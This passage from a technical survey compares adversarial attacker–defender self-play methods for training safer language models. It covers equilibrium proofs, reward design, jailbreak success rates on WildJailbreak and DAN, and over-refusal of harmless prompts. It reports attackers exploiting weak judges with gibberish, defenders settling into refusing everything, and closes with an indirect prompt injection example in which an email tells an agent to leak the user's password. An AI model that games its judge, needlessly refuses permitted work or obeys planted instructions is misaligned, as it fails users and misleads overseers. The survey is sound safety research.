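Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, $r(x,\nu^*(x)) \ge 0$ for every prompt $x$. The proof is by contradiction:

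1. Suppose some prompt $x_0$ draws an unsafe reply from $\nu^*$. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to $x_0$, so it must already be holding the defender to −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

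The argument works for any $x_0$, including prompts the equilibrium attacker never sends, because it requires only that the attacker could send them.

### A defender that is safe only on average

The notation $\nu^*(x)$ and the full proof in the paper's appendix both assume that the defender gives a single fixed reply to each prompt. But a language model normally samples its replies, so the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe ones. Sending $x_0$ then no longer keeps the defender at −1, and the first step fails.

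A weaker result survives. At equilibrium, the defender's *average* score on each prompt must be at least 0, or the attacker would switch to that prompt. If the defender replies unsafely with probability $q$, and the best safe reply to the prompt scores $M$, then

$$-q + (1-q)M \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \le \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

The defender could reply unsafely up to half the time when a safe answer can score 1, and up to a fifth of the time when the best safe answer scores 0.25. When nothing scores better than a refusal, the limit is zero, and the theorem holds as stated. Unsafe replies are possible only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send at equilibrium. On prompts it does send, replacing an unsafe reply with a refusal would raise the defender's reward, so an equilibrium defender never replies unsafely to them.

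Liu and colleagues sampled replies during training but ran their safety tests at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. This fixes the defender's reply to each prompt, but the policy being tested is then different from the one that played the game, and its most likely reply could be the unsafe one.

Suppose the attacker has only two prompts. One asks for help with a fraud, and no reply to it scores better than a refusal. The other is a question about cleaning products, to which a useful answer scores 1 and a dangerous one −1. Here are three possible defenders:

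| Defender | Reply to the fraud request | Reply to the cleaning question | Average score on the cleaning question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | Refusal | Useful or dangerous answer, half the time each | 0 |
| Always refuses | Refusal | Refusal | 0 |
| Ideal | Refusal | Useful answer | 1 |

If the attacker always sends the fraud request, each of these defenders is in equilibrium with the attacker. No defender can score above 0 on that request, and the attacker can't push the score below 0 by switching to the cleaning question.

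### The equilibrium that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence to equilibrium would not show that a model is useful. It keeps the theorem's assumptions and constructs two equilibria, which correspond to the last two rows of the table.

In one equilibrium, the defender refuses every prompt, which earns it 0 against any attacker, and the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply strategy earns the defender more than 0 on average. The defender then has no reason to start answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0.

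In the other case, the defender is an oracle that gives the highest-scoring reply to every prompt. It refuses or safely deflects malicious requests, for which the best possible score is 0, and answers everything else as helpfully as it can. The attacker does best by sending only malicious requests, since the defender would score above 0 on any other prompt.

Both equilibria have a payoff of 0, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, yet La Malfa and colleagues describe them as the equilibria with the lowest and highest payoffs for the defender. The two defenders differ in how useful they are, but the game's reward doesn't reflect this because the attacker never sends a prompt that would reveal it.

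Their always-refuse construction also restricts the attacker to policies close to a reference attacker that already produces mostly malicious prompts. They prove that shifting a fraction $\delta$ of the attacker's probability to other prompts changes the defender's expected reward by at most $2\delta$. The defender could still gain slightly by answering under this bound, so they add the condition that the defender can't gain at all. The two-prompt example doesn't need the restriction on the attacker because one malicious prompt is enough to make refusing everything an equilibrium.

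Researchers from both teams later made the same point in *Reflections and Fragments*. They consider a game that scores only malicious conversations, with −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, so a defender that refuses everything earns the highest possible payoff. They propose instead to consider only defenders that never fail on malicious conversations, and to choose the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness on harmless conversations.

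### A stricter kind of equilibrium

Both the coin-tosser and the defender that always refuses behave badly only on a prompt the attacker never sends. Nash equilibrium is known to be weak in games where players take turns, because it barely restricts what a player would do in situations that don't come up. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes the usual remedy, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves. In the red-teaming game, the defender must then give a best reply to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it.

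*MAGIC* adopts this definition and proves that every reply the defender might give to any prompt is then safe, provided that some refusal or safe fallback never scores below 0. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored below 0, it could do better by giving the fallback instead. In the two-prompt example, only the ideal defender passes this test.

The stronger result comes from a stronger assumption. The definition already requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, so the proof doesn't need the attacker. But training directly improves the defender's replies only to the prompts it receives, and any effect on other prompts depends on how well the model generalises.

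### The rewards used in training

Liu and colleagues have a good reply to the always-refuse objection, because the rewards they actually train with penalise refusing harmless prompts. With both parts of the reward set to 1, the defender gets 0 instead of 2 for refusing a harmless prompt.

These rewards support a stronger argument than the one in Theorem 1. A defender that refuses every prompt WildGuard labels harmful, and safely answers the rest, earns the maximum reward of 2 every time. An equilibrium defender must therefore also average 2, or it could do better by switching to that policy. If it averaged less than 2 on any prompt the attacker could send, the attacker would send that prompt more often. So at equilibrium, every reply to every available prompt must earn 2, which rules out both the coin-tosser and the defender that always refuses. The argument depends on the harmless seeds,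 because without them refusing everything would also earn the maximum.

Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to training slightly differently, treating the format and faithfulness bonuses as constraints on the players. A valid attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and a valid defender must not refuse harmless queries. They claim that the theorem then applies "verbatim", but its proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids. Replacing that defender with one that refuses only harmful prompts repairs the proof.

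In practice the bonuses are only soft penalties. Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties keep the result close to the constrained equilibrium, but they don't calculate how large the penalties must be.

Over-refusal is still a practical problem in the trained models, though much milder than the theoretical worst case of always refusing. After self-play with instruction data, Qwen2.5-14B answered 96.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, down from 99.2%. The abliterated Llama model's rate dropped further, from 99.2% to 80.6%. In the multi-turn experiments of *Reflections and Fragments*, Google's Gemma 4 model refused 10.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training, up from 0.1%, while the attack success rate fell only from 42.1% to 36.2%.

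### From equilibrium to a trained model

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. According to *MAGIC*, an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. The definition of equilibrium also assumes that each player can change its policy without changing the other's, which is impossible when both roles share one set of weights.

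Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that training gets close enough to equilibrium the fact that the defender's replies were judged harmless nearly 100% of the time by the end. But their defender-only control also reached nearly 100%, which they attribute to overfitting. A high score against the current attacker shows only that this attacker has stopped finding weaknesses. The trained Qwen2.5-14B still failed against more than a third of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks, so it was far from safe on every prompt.

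Getting close to equilibrium would still give a weaker guarantee. Under the theorem's scoring, the defender's average score on any prompt is at least minus the exploitability. If exploitability is 0.1 and no reply to a given prompt scores better than a refusal, the defender replies unsafely to that prompt at most 10% of the time. An attacker could raise the chance of getting an unsafe reply by trying repeatedly.

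Even at an exact equilibrium, "safe" would mean only that the reward model scored the reply as safe. Liu and colleagues found gains with a second classifier, which is good evidence that the average improvement is real. But the theorem is about the worst prompt, and a classifier with a low average error rate can still be wrong about most replies on one obscure topic.

The guarantee also covers only prompts that the attacker can produce. The defender trained on about 13,000 rewritten prompts, if each seed was used once, whereas in the proof the attacker can pick any prompt and send it every time. The KL penalty discourages the attacker from doing that, but a real user who finds the same prompt faces no such penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 100-token attack a 5% probability. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty for always sending that attack is $0.01 \times 100 \times \ln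 20 \approx 3$, while turning a certain loss into a certain win adds only 4 to the attacker's reward.

The theorem doesn't cover conversations with several turns. *Reflections and Fragments* studies *mosaic attacks*, which split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately. The same question can be innocent in one conversation and complete an attack in another. A defender that sees only that question must treat both cases alike, so it can't be perfectly safe and still help the innocent user. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the piece that reveals the attack may have come earlier.

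The paper's solution is a "watchman", a running summary of what the defender needs to decide whether the next answer is safe. In the worst case, tracking $m$ relevant pieces of information takes $2^m$ states, or about a million for 20 pieces, but storing the current state takes only 20 bits. Recognising which combinations are dangerous may be harder. If the watchman misses a dangerous turn at most 1% of the time, the paper's upper bound on the failure rate over a ten-turn conversation is 10%.

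### Training a new attacker against the finished defender

Researchers can measure how far a defender is from this ideal without knowing whether training reached equilibrium. They can freeze the trained defender, train a new attacker against it, and compare the new attacker's success rate with the original attacker's. If the original attacker succeeds 3% of the time and the new one 40%, the original attacker could have gained at least 37 percentage points by changing its policy, so the pair was far from equilibrium.

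Game researchers have used this test for years. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents with search and reinforcement learning because computing a perfect reply is infeasible in large games. In small games their estimate converged to the true exploitability, and in large ones the trained opponents learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trains a separate opponent for each position at the table. Training against a frozen player is easier because its strategy doesn't change.

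It is also useful to measure how much training an adversary needs to find a weakness. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) found that, in simulated games, a new adversary could on average exploit a self-play policy after less than 60% as many training steps as the policy had taken. Adversaries needed more training to exploit policies that had been trained against a population of opponents.

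A weak reply makes exploitability look smaller than it is, as with GRTS. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a study of the board game Diplomacy, therefore describes measured exploitability as only a lower bound. A failure to break the defender would be more convincing if several attackers were trained from different starting models with little or no KL penalty.

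Cross-play is an easier but weaker version of the test. La Malfa and colleagues ran attackers trained with their own method against Self-RedTeam defenders with 3 and 7 billion weights. GPT-5.4 judged the attacks successful on 17% and 18% of 100 harmful requests. Attackers trained against those specific defenders would probably do better. Some of the successes may also reflect a difference between what GPT-5.4 and WildGuard classify as harmful.

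Liu and colleagues could run the full test with little extra setup, since their attacker-only control already trains an attacker against a fixed defender. With WildGuard as the judge, the test would measure how close the defender is to an equilibrium of the game it trained on. People or a different classifier could then check the successful attacks to determine how many were real failures. The same frozen defender would also need a separate test for over-refusal.

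## Should the two roles share weights, and must one lose what the other wins?

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights, and each loses most of what the other gains. Later designs drop one or both of these features. Separate weights have produced stronger attackers, but the evidence that they produce safer defenders is mixed. None of the main studies changes the zero-sum reward while keeping everything else the same.

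### The case for one model and the case for two

With shared weights, a developer trains and stores one model instead of two. La Malfa and colleagues, who argue for separation, accept that sharing makes training more stable. Practising attacks may also make the model a better defender. A model that has learned to hide a request for malware inside a story might recognise the same trick when defending. Self-RedTeam's results don't establish this, because its defender may have improved by training on attacks that kept changing, which a separate attacker could also have supplied.

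Paulus and colleagues point out that sharing weights leaves the defender able to write attacks, which makes it risky to deploy. A safety-trained attacker may also refuse to attack, as Llama often did in Self-RedTeam. A separate attacker can refuse too, but the developer can then fix the problem without changing the defender. Paulus and colleagues did this by using a Llama attacker with its safety training removed.

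### How a defender's update can change the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues have a more mathematical objection. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $J_D$ the defender's expected reward and $J_A$ the attacker's. If the defender takes a small step of size $\eta$ along its gradient, the attacker's expected reward becomes

$$J_A(\theta^+) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D\rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

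The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. The last term is negligible for small steps.

Taken literally, this formula says little about sharing. In a zero-sum game $J_A = -J_D$, so the two gradients are exact opposites and the inner product can never be positive. The argument becomes more informative if each player's gradient covers only its own text, as it does in the combined update that La Malfa and colleagues write down. Let $g_D$ be the direction that improves the defender's replies to the current prompts, and $g_A$ the direction that improves the attacker's prompts against the current replies. To first order, a step along $g_D$ changes the attacker's reward by

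$$\eta\left(\langle g_A, g_D\rangle - \lVert g_D\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term is the side effect of sharing weights, because the step also changes the prompts the attacker writes. The second term is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, which would occur with separate weights too.

If a model has only two weights, with $g_D = (2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker loses $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ when the roles have separate weights. With shared weights and $g_A = (-2, 1)$, the inner product is −3, and the attacker loses another 0.3 because its prompts get worse. With $g_A = (2, -1)$ instead, the inner product is +3, and the attacker regains 0.3 because practice at defending improves its prompts.

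Sharing weights can therefore weaken the attacker or strengthen it, and La Malfa and colleagues don't measure which happens in a trained model. They predict that the model will settle into "self-consistency", where it stops writing attacks it already resists but doesn't find stronger ones. But a separate attacker also learns to drop prompts that fail and repeat those that work, so only the side effect is specific to shared weights.

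### Two adapters on one frozen model

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), gives each role its own LoRA adapter. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation: to a frozen weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The attacker and defender use the same $W$ with different adapters, so only one full model is kept in memory. Updating one adapter doesn't change the other, which removes the side effect.

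La Malfa and colleagues otherwise kept Self-RedTeam's instructions, source of seeds, reward classifier and basic learning method. They compared the two on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
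| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

ABS is clearly better on the smallest model, but Self-RedTeam does as well or better on both tests at the larger sizes. On the DAN prompts, ABS is ahead at every size, though by only 2 to 4 points on the larger models.

The gain on the 3B model may come from freezing the base model rather than from separating the roles. Self-RedTeam lowered that model's average on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS lowered it only to 73.8%. Training a single shared adapter for both roles would distinguish the two explanations, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a run. They also tried several adapter sizes and stopping points and chose one version of each model for the main results, which gives ABS a small advantage.

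They then had the attackers and defenders from the two methods play each other. GPT-5.4 judged the replies to 100 harmful requests:

| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original Qwen | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows hold the defender fixed, so they are good evidence that ABS trains a stronger attacker. Some of the difference is basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the games, the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt itself. The ABS attacker also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens on the 3B model against 59 for Self-RedTeam.

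La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive, but that defender faced the stronger attacker. At 7B, the ABS defender reduced the success rate of Self-RedTeam's attacks from 9% to 6%, a drop of a third, and the Self-RedTeam defender reduced the success rate of ABS's attacks from 24% to 18%, a drop of a quarter. A sample of 100 requests is too small to distinguish those two reductions.

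Adapter training was sometimes unstable, and collapsed models typically produced nonsense, such as a row of exclamation marks. After one 7B run collapsed, the model's measured attack success rate was 100% on DAN and 98.4% on HarmBench, though it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The safety tests had presumably counted nonsense as successful attacks.

### Why gibberish can be a winning move

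Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to prevent an attacker from exploiting that kind of mistake. It has two separate models, each with its own reward. The defender should comply with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with *deflection*, which means engaging with the user and steering towards safe, related information. Under the judge's published instructions, a plain refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive redirection scores 8 to 10. In Self-RedTeam, a redirection can never earn more than a refusal.

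Suppose a judge scores three possible replies like this:

| Reply | Deflection | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful redirection | 9 | 1 |
| Full answer | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

When the seed is harmful, the defender receives the deflection score. A zero-sum attacker receives the negative of that score, so it gets −9 for a redirection and 0 for either a full answer or gibberish. It therefore earns the same reward for a real jailbreak as for a prompt that confuses the model. When the seed is harmless, the defender receives the compliance score. The attacker then gets −1 for a needless redirection and 0 for gibberish, so gibberish is its best result. A defender learns little about disguised requests from an attacker that can win by confusing it.

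AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. The attacker receives the compliance score when the seed is harmful and the deflection score when the seed is harmless. The attacker now scores 9 for eliciting a dangerous answer or a needless deflection, and 0 for eliciting gibberish.

This loophole depends on how the judge measures failure, and not every zero-sum reward has it. If Self-RedTeam's classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker earns 0 on a harmful prompt, where a real jailbreak earns 2, and loses 2 on a harmless prompt. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a game that gives the attacker a score for harmful success and the defender one minus that score. A reply must be on topic to count as a success, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing in this game.

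Paulus and colleagues say that a zero-sum version of AdvGame would not produce a robust defender, but they didn't test one in their ablations (runs that remove one component at a time).

### Learning from pairs of prompts and replies

For each seed, AdvGame goes through these steps:

1. The attacker writes two different prompts from the seed.
2. A judge checks whether each prompt is faithful to the seed. An unfaithful prompt can never beat a faithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the seed is dropped.
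3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one by the defender's standard.
4. If both prompts are faithful, the judge compares the winning replies by the attacker's standard to decide which prompt was better.
5. Both models train on their own winners and losers.

The fourth step makes the attacker's task harder, since its prompt must work against the better of two replies. Paulus and colleagues found that this made the defender slightly better.

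The judge's task is to pick the better of two replies, but its published instructions are to score each one out of ten. It sees both replies before scoring either, so its standard has to be consistent only within a single comparison.

The defender's loss is direct preference optimisation applied to newly written replies:

$$\ell_{\text{def}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\nu_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\nu_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\nu_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\nu_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

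Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning reply, $y_l$ the losing one, $\nu_\theta$ the defender and $\nu_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version. The attacker's loss compares two prompts in the same way:

$$\ell_{\text{att}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\mu_\phi(x_w \mid c,s)\,\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c,s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c,s)\,\mu_\phi(x_l \mid c,s)}\right),$$

where $s$ is the seed and $c$ says whether it is harmful or harmless. The attacker $\mu_\phi$ sees both, while the defender sees only $x$.

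At the start of training, the fraction inside each logarithm is 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the defender doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the fraction becomes 4. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.626, so the defender can still learn a lot from the pair. A variant of AdvGame based on identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses a squared loss that is smallest at a fixed gap between winner and loser, which discourages the model from widening the gap without limit.

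The slow-moving copies that write the text in these games are *exponential moving averages* (EMA) of the two models' weights. With a decay rate of 0.95, each step keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the current model, so half of the old average remains after about 14 steps. The paper's formula swaps these proportions. This is presumably a mistake, because the average would then be almost identical to the current model and removing it should make little difference, but removing it made a large difference.

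### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their training judges were Qwen2.5-32B for the Qwen games and a 70-billion-weight Llama model, with its safety training removed, for the Llama games. For the safety tests they used GPT-4o. They took Self-RedTeam's published Qwen model and trained a Llama version themselves with its public code. In this table, the first four rows are attack success rates, where lower is better:

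| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, before | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
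| ArenaHard, answer quality | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame is far safer than Self-RedTeam and gives better answers, but it refuses a few more harmless prompts. AdvGame did less well on Llama, where it barely reduced the success of DAN attacks, and the model answered 70% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from nearly all of them. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write a wide range of suspicious-looking harmless prompts.

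Both models largely kept their general ability. Their MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the originals. On IFBench, which tests instruction-following, Qwen rose from 29.4 to 30.7 and Llama fell from 28.2 to 26.4.

The ablations on Qwen suggest that the judge and the averaged models matter more than whether the attacker learns:

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
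| AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Squared loss (IPO) | 7.8% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores replies separately | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Current models write the text | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 22.3% | 14.9% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 61 points, and 53 of those points came without training the attacker. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining failures, which is worthwhile but a small share of the total reduction.

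Separate scoring gave higher rewards during training, but the resulting model was less safe on every test. A 7-billion-weight judge also gave higher rewards than the 32-billion-weight one. Both results are consistent with the players learning to exploit a weaker judge.

The last version in the table, trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), comes closest to isolating this section's two questions. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Like Self-RedTeam, this version learns from scalar rewards, but it has separate weights and swapped goals. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against it, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Separate weights and swapped goals may therefore explain a good part of AdvGame's lead, but the training judge and the learning algorithm also differ. On Llama, the GRPO version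 cut the success rate of these attacks to 1.5%, but it answered only 45.6% of the disguised harmless prompts.

Averaging doesn't help with every algorithm either. When averaged models generated the text for GRPO, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time instead of 22.3%.

AdvGame also produced a useful attacker. Paulus and colleagues gave it ten attempts at each HarmBench request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The Qwen attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender. Two established search methods, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8% of requests against the original Qwen model, though neither had been trained on it. For the Llama attacker, the three figures were 34.4%, 15.9% and 9.7%. The attacks therefore work on other versions of the same base model,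 but the tests don't cover other model families.

### Does AdvGame have only one equilibrium?

Paulus and colleagues claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They argue that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so it doesn't depend on the attacker. The KL penalty gives each of these problems exactly one solution. The attacker's best policy against that defender is then unique too.

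This would work if the defender knew the seed and whether it was harmful. But the defender sees only the prompt, and the same prompt could come from different seeds. Suppose the prompt asks how to open a door lock without its key. The seed could have been a request for help with a burglary or a question from someone locked out at home.

The defender's best reply has to average over these possibilities:

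$$\nu^*(y \mid x) \propto \nu_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(c,s) \mid x}\big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\big]\right).$$

The expectation is over the seeds that could have produced prompt $x$, and it depends on how often the attacker turns each seed into that text. Suppose the right kind of reply is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0, and the reference model is equally likely to deflect or comply. With $\beta = 0.1$, the defender should deflect 88% of the time if 60% of these prompts come from burglary seeds, but only 12% of the time if 40% do. The defender's problem therefore depends on the attacker, so the proof fails.

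According to the paper's appendix, the defender must infer the seed and class from the prompt. But the equilibrium defender described there is a policy that depends on both, and the trained defender can't follow that policy unless every prompt reveals enough about the seed and class.

There may still be only one equilibrium even if the proof fails. In the lock example, using the text more often for burglary makes the defender more suspicious, which makes the text less useful for burglary. This tends to push play towards a single equilibrium.

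With other ambiguities, a KL penalty alone can't guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose two harmful seeds, one about fraud and one about burglary, can each lead to either of two vague wordings. The defender earns 1 for a redirection on the right topic and 0 for one on the wrong topic. The attacker earns 0.2 when the redirection is on topic, because even a safe answer about the right subject complies slightly more than an irrelevant one. Both players then benefit from a shared code in which the first wording usually means fraud and the second burglary, or the reverse. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference models assign equal probability to each option, each code is an equilibrium, with the attacker following it 88% of the time.

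AdvGame's experimental results don't depend on the uniqueness claim. But without it, two training runs could settle into different equilibria, even with perfect optimisation.

### Separate models with a nearly zero-sum reward

*MAGIC* uses separate models for the attacker and defender but keeps a reward that is zero-sum, apart from a bonus for the attacker's formatting. The attacker first learns to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns training with GRPO, so one stays fixed while the other learns.

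With the same test judge, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 70.1% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% against Self-RedTeam and 19.8% against MAGIC, so a nearly zero-sum reward didn't prevent large gains in safety. After training, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered rose slightly at 7B, from 94.0% to 94.5%, but fell at 14B, from 93.6% to 88.8%.

Training the attacker had a different benefit here than in AdvGame:

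| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attacks | Disguised harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker without example attacks | 8.0% | 87.6% | 28.2% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The full method let through more attacks than any simpler version, but its defender refused fewer disguised harmless prompts. It also wrote better answers than the two versions with a weaker or frozen attacker. One possible reason is that a good attacker makes harmless requests look suspicious too, so the defender can't succeed by reacting to the disguise alone.

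The paper calls its framework multi-turn, but in the published training algorithm the attacker sends one prompt and the defender gives one reply. In a separate test with longer conversations, attackers eventually succeeded against the finished model on 85.4% of harmful requests, a small improvement over 94.9% for the original model and 89.9% for Self-RedTeam.

### Separate reward channels and a head start for the attacker

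AdvGRPO also trains two models in turn, but it gives them several rewards. The attacker gets one for drawing out a harmful reply and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps the original request. Reasoning attackers get a third for committing to the task in their private reasoning. The defender's reward depends on safety for harmful requests and on helpfulness for harmless ones. The attacker works only on harmful requests, so the harmless ones reach the defender undisguised.

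Adding rewards together can hide differences in the rewards that vary less. Suppose four attacks earn 0, 0, 1 and 1 for success and 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for prompt quality. If GRPO normalises the totals, the advantages are about −1.09, −0.90, 0.90 and 1.09, so quality has little effect on them. AdvGRPO first normalises each reward separately. Success then contributes −1, −1, 1 and 1, and quality contributes −1, 1, −1 and 1, which gives both equal influence.

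The attacker also trains alone before the contest begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both players started untrained, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. A Llama model without safety training succeeded in only 14.1% of single-prompt attacks on GPT-4.1, while a trained 7B attacker succeeded in 72.5%.

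Over three runs, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the full method's defender 21.8% of the time on average. The rate was 30.4% without separate normalisation and 32.1% without the attacker's head start. These differences could be due to chance, because results in the two reduced versions varied by about 15 to 17 points between runs, though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the increases as sharp.

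The experiment weakens the case against GRPO. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in AdvGame, but every version of AdvGRPO trained stably. AdvGRPO's attackers still ended up using a narrow set of tactics, and two methods meant to keep their wording varied didn't fix this.

### A third role, or no contest at all

According to La Malfa and colleagues, Tan and colleagues' TriPlay-RL (2026) adds an evaluator as a third role to stabilise the contest between attacker and defender.

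In WaltzRL (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the two roles cooperate instead of competing. Paulus and colleagues describe it as a collaborative game in which the defender and a safety judge train together. This removes the need to decide how to reward an attacker, but a partner that helps the defender has less incentive to search for its weaknesses, so the difficult prompts have to come from another source.

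### Which results are comparable?

Four of these papers test Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, but the original model's failure rate ranges from about 70% to 90%:

| Method | Test judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Default in Ai2's test suite | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
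| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 41.1%, copied | 31.7% |

The ABS comparison is the most closely matched, because both methods use the same starting models, seed collection, reward classifier and tests. In AdvGame's comparison, the two methods use the same starting model, seed collection and test judge, but they learned from different judges.

MAGIC's comparison on Qwen also has a common test judge, but that judge, Qwen3Guard, supplied MAGIC's training reward. Qwen3Guard rated 1.9% of the 7B model's replies to unrewritten HarmBench requests as harmful. In another of the paper's tests, apparently on the same kind of request, GPT-4o rated 13.4% as harmful. MAGIC's failure rate was still lower than Self-RedTeam's, by 31% with GPT-4o as judge (13.4% against 19.4%) and by 60% with Qwen3Guard (1.9% against 4.7%). For Llama, the Self-RedTeam figures come from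 the original paper, so even the test judge may differ.

AdvGRPO's comparison is the least reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, which used a different judge. They also took their harmful training requests from a different dataset, AdvBench. They report that AdvGRPO answers 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and AdvGame answers 81.2%. But the original model scored 95.6% in their tests and 82.4% in AdvGame's, so nearly all of that gap existed before either method began training.

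## Do such games protect agents that read untrusted text and use tools?

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, message or file, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message might tell the agent to send the user's password to the attacker.

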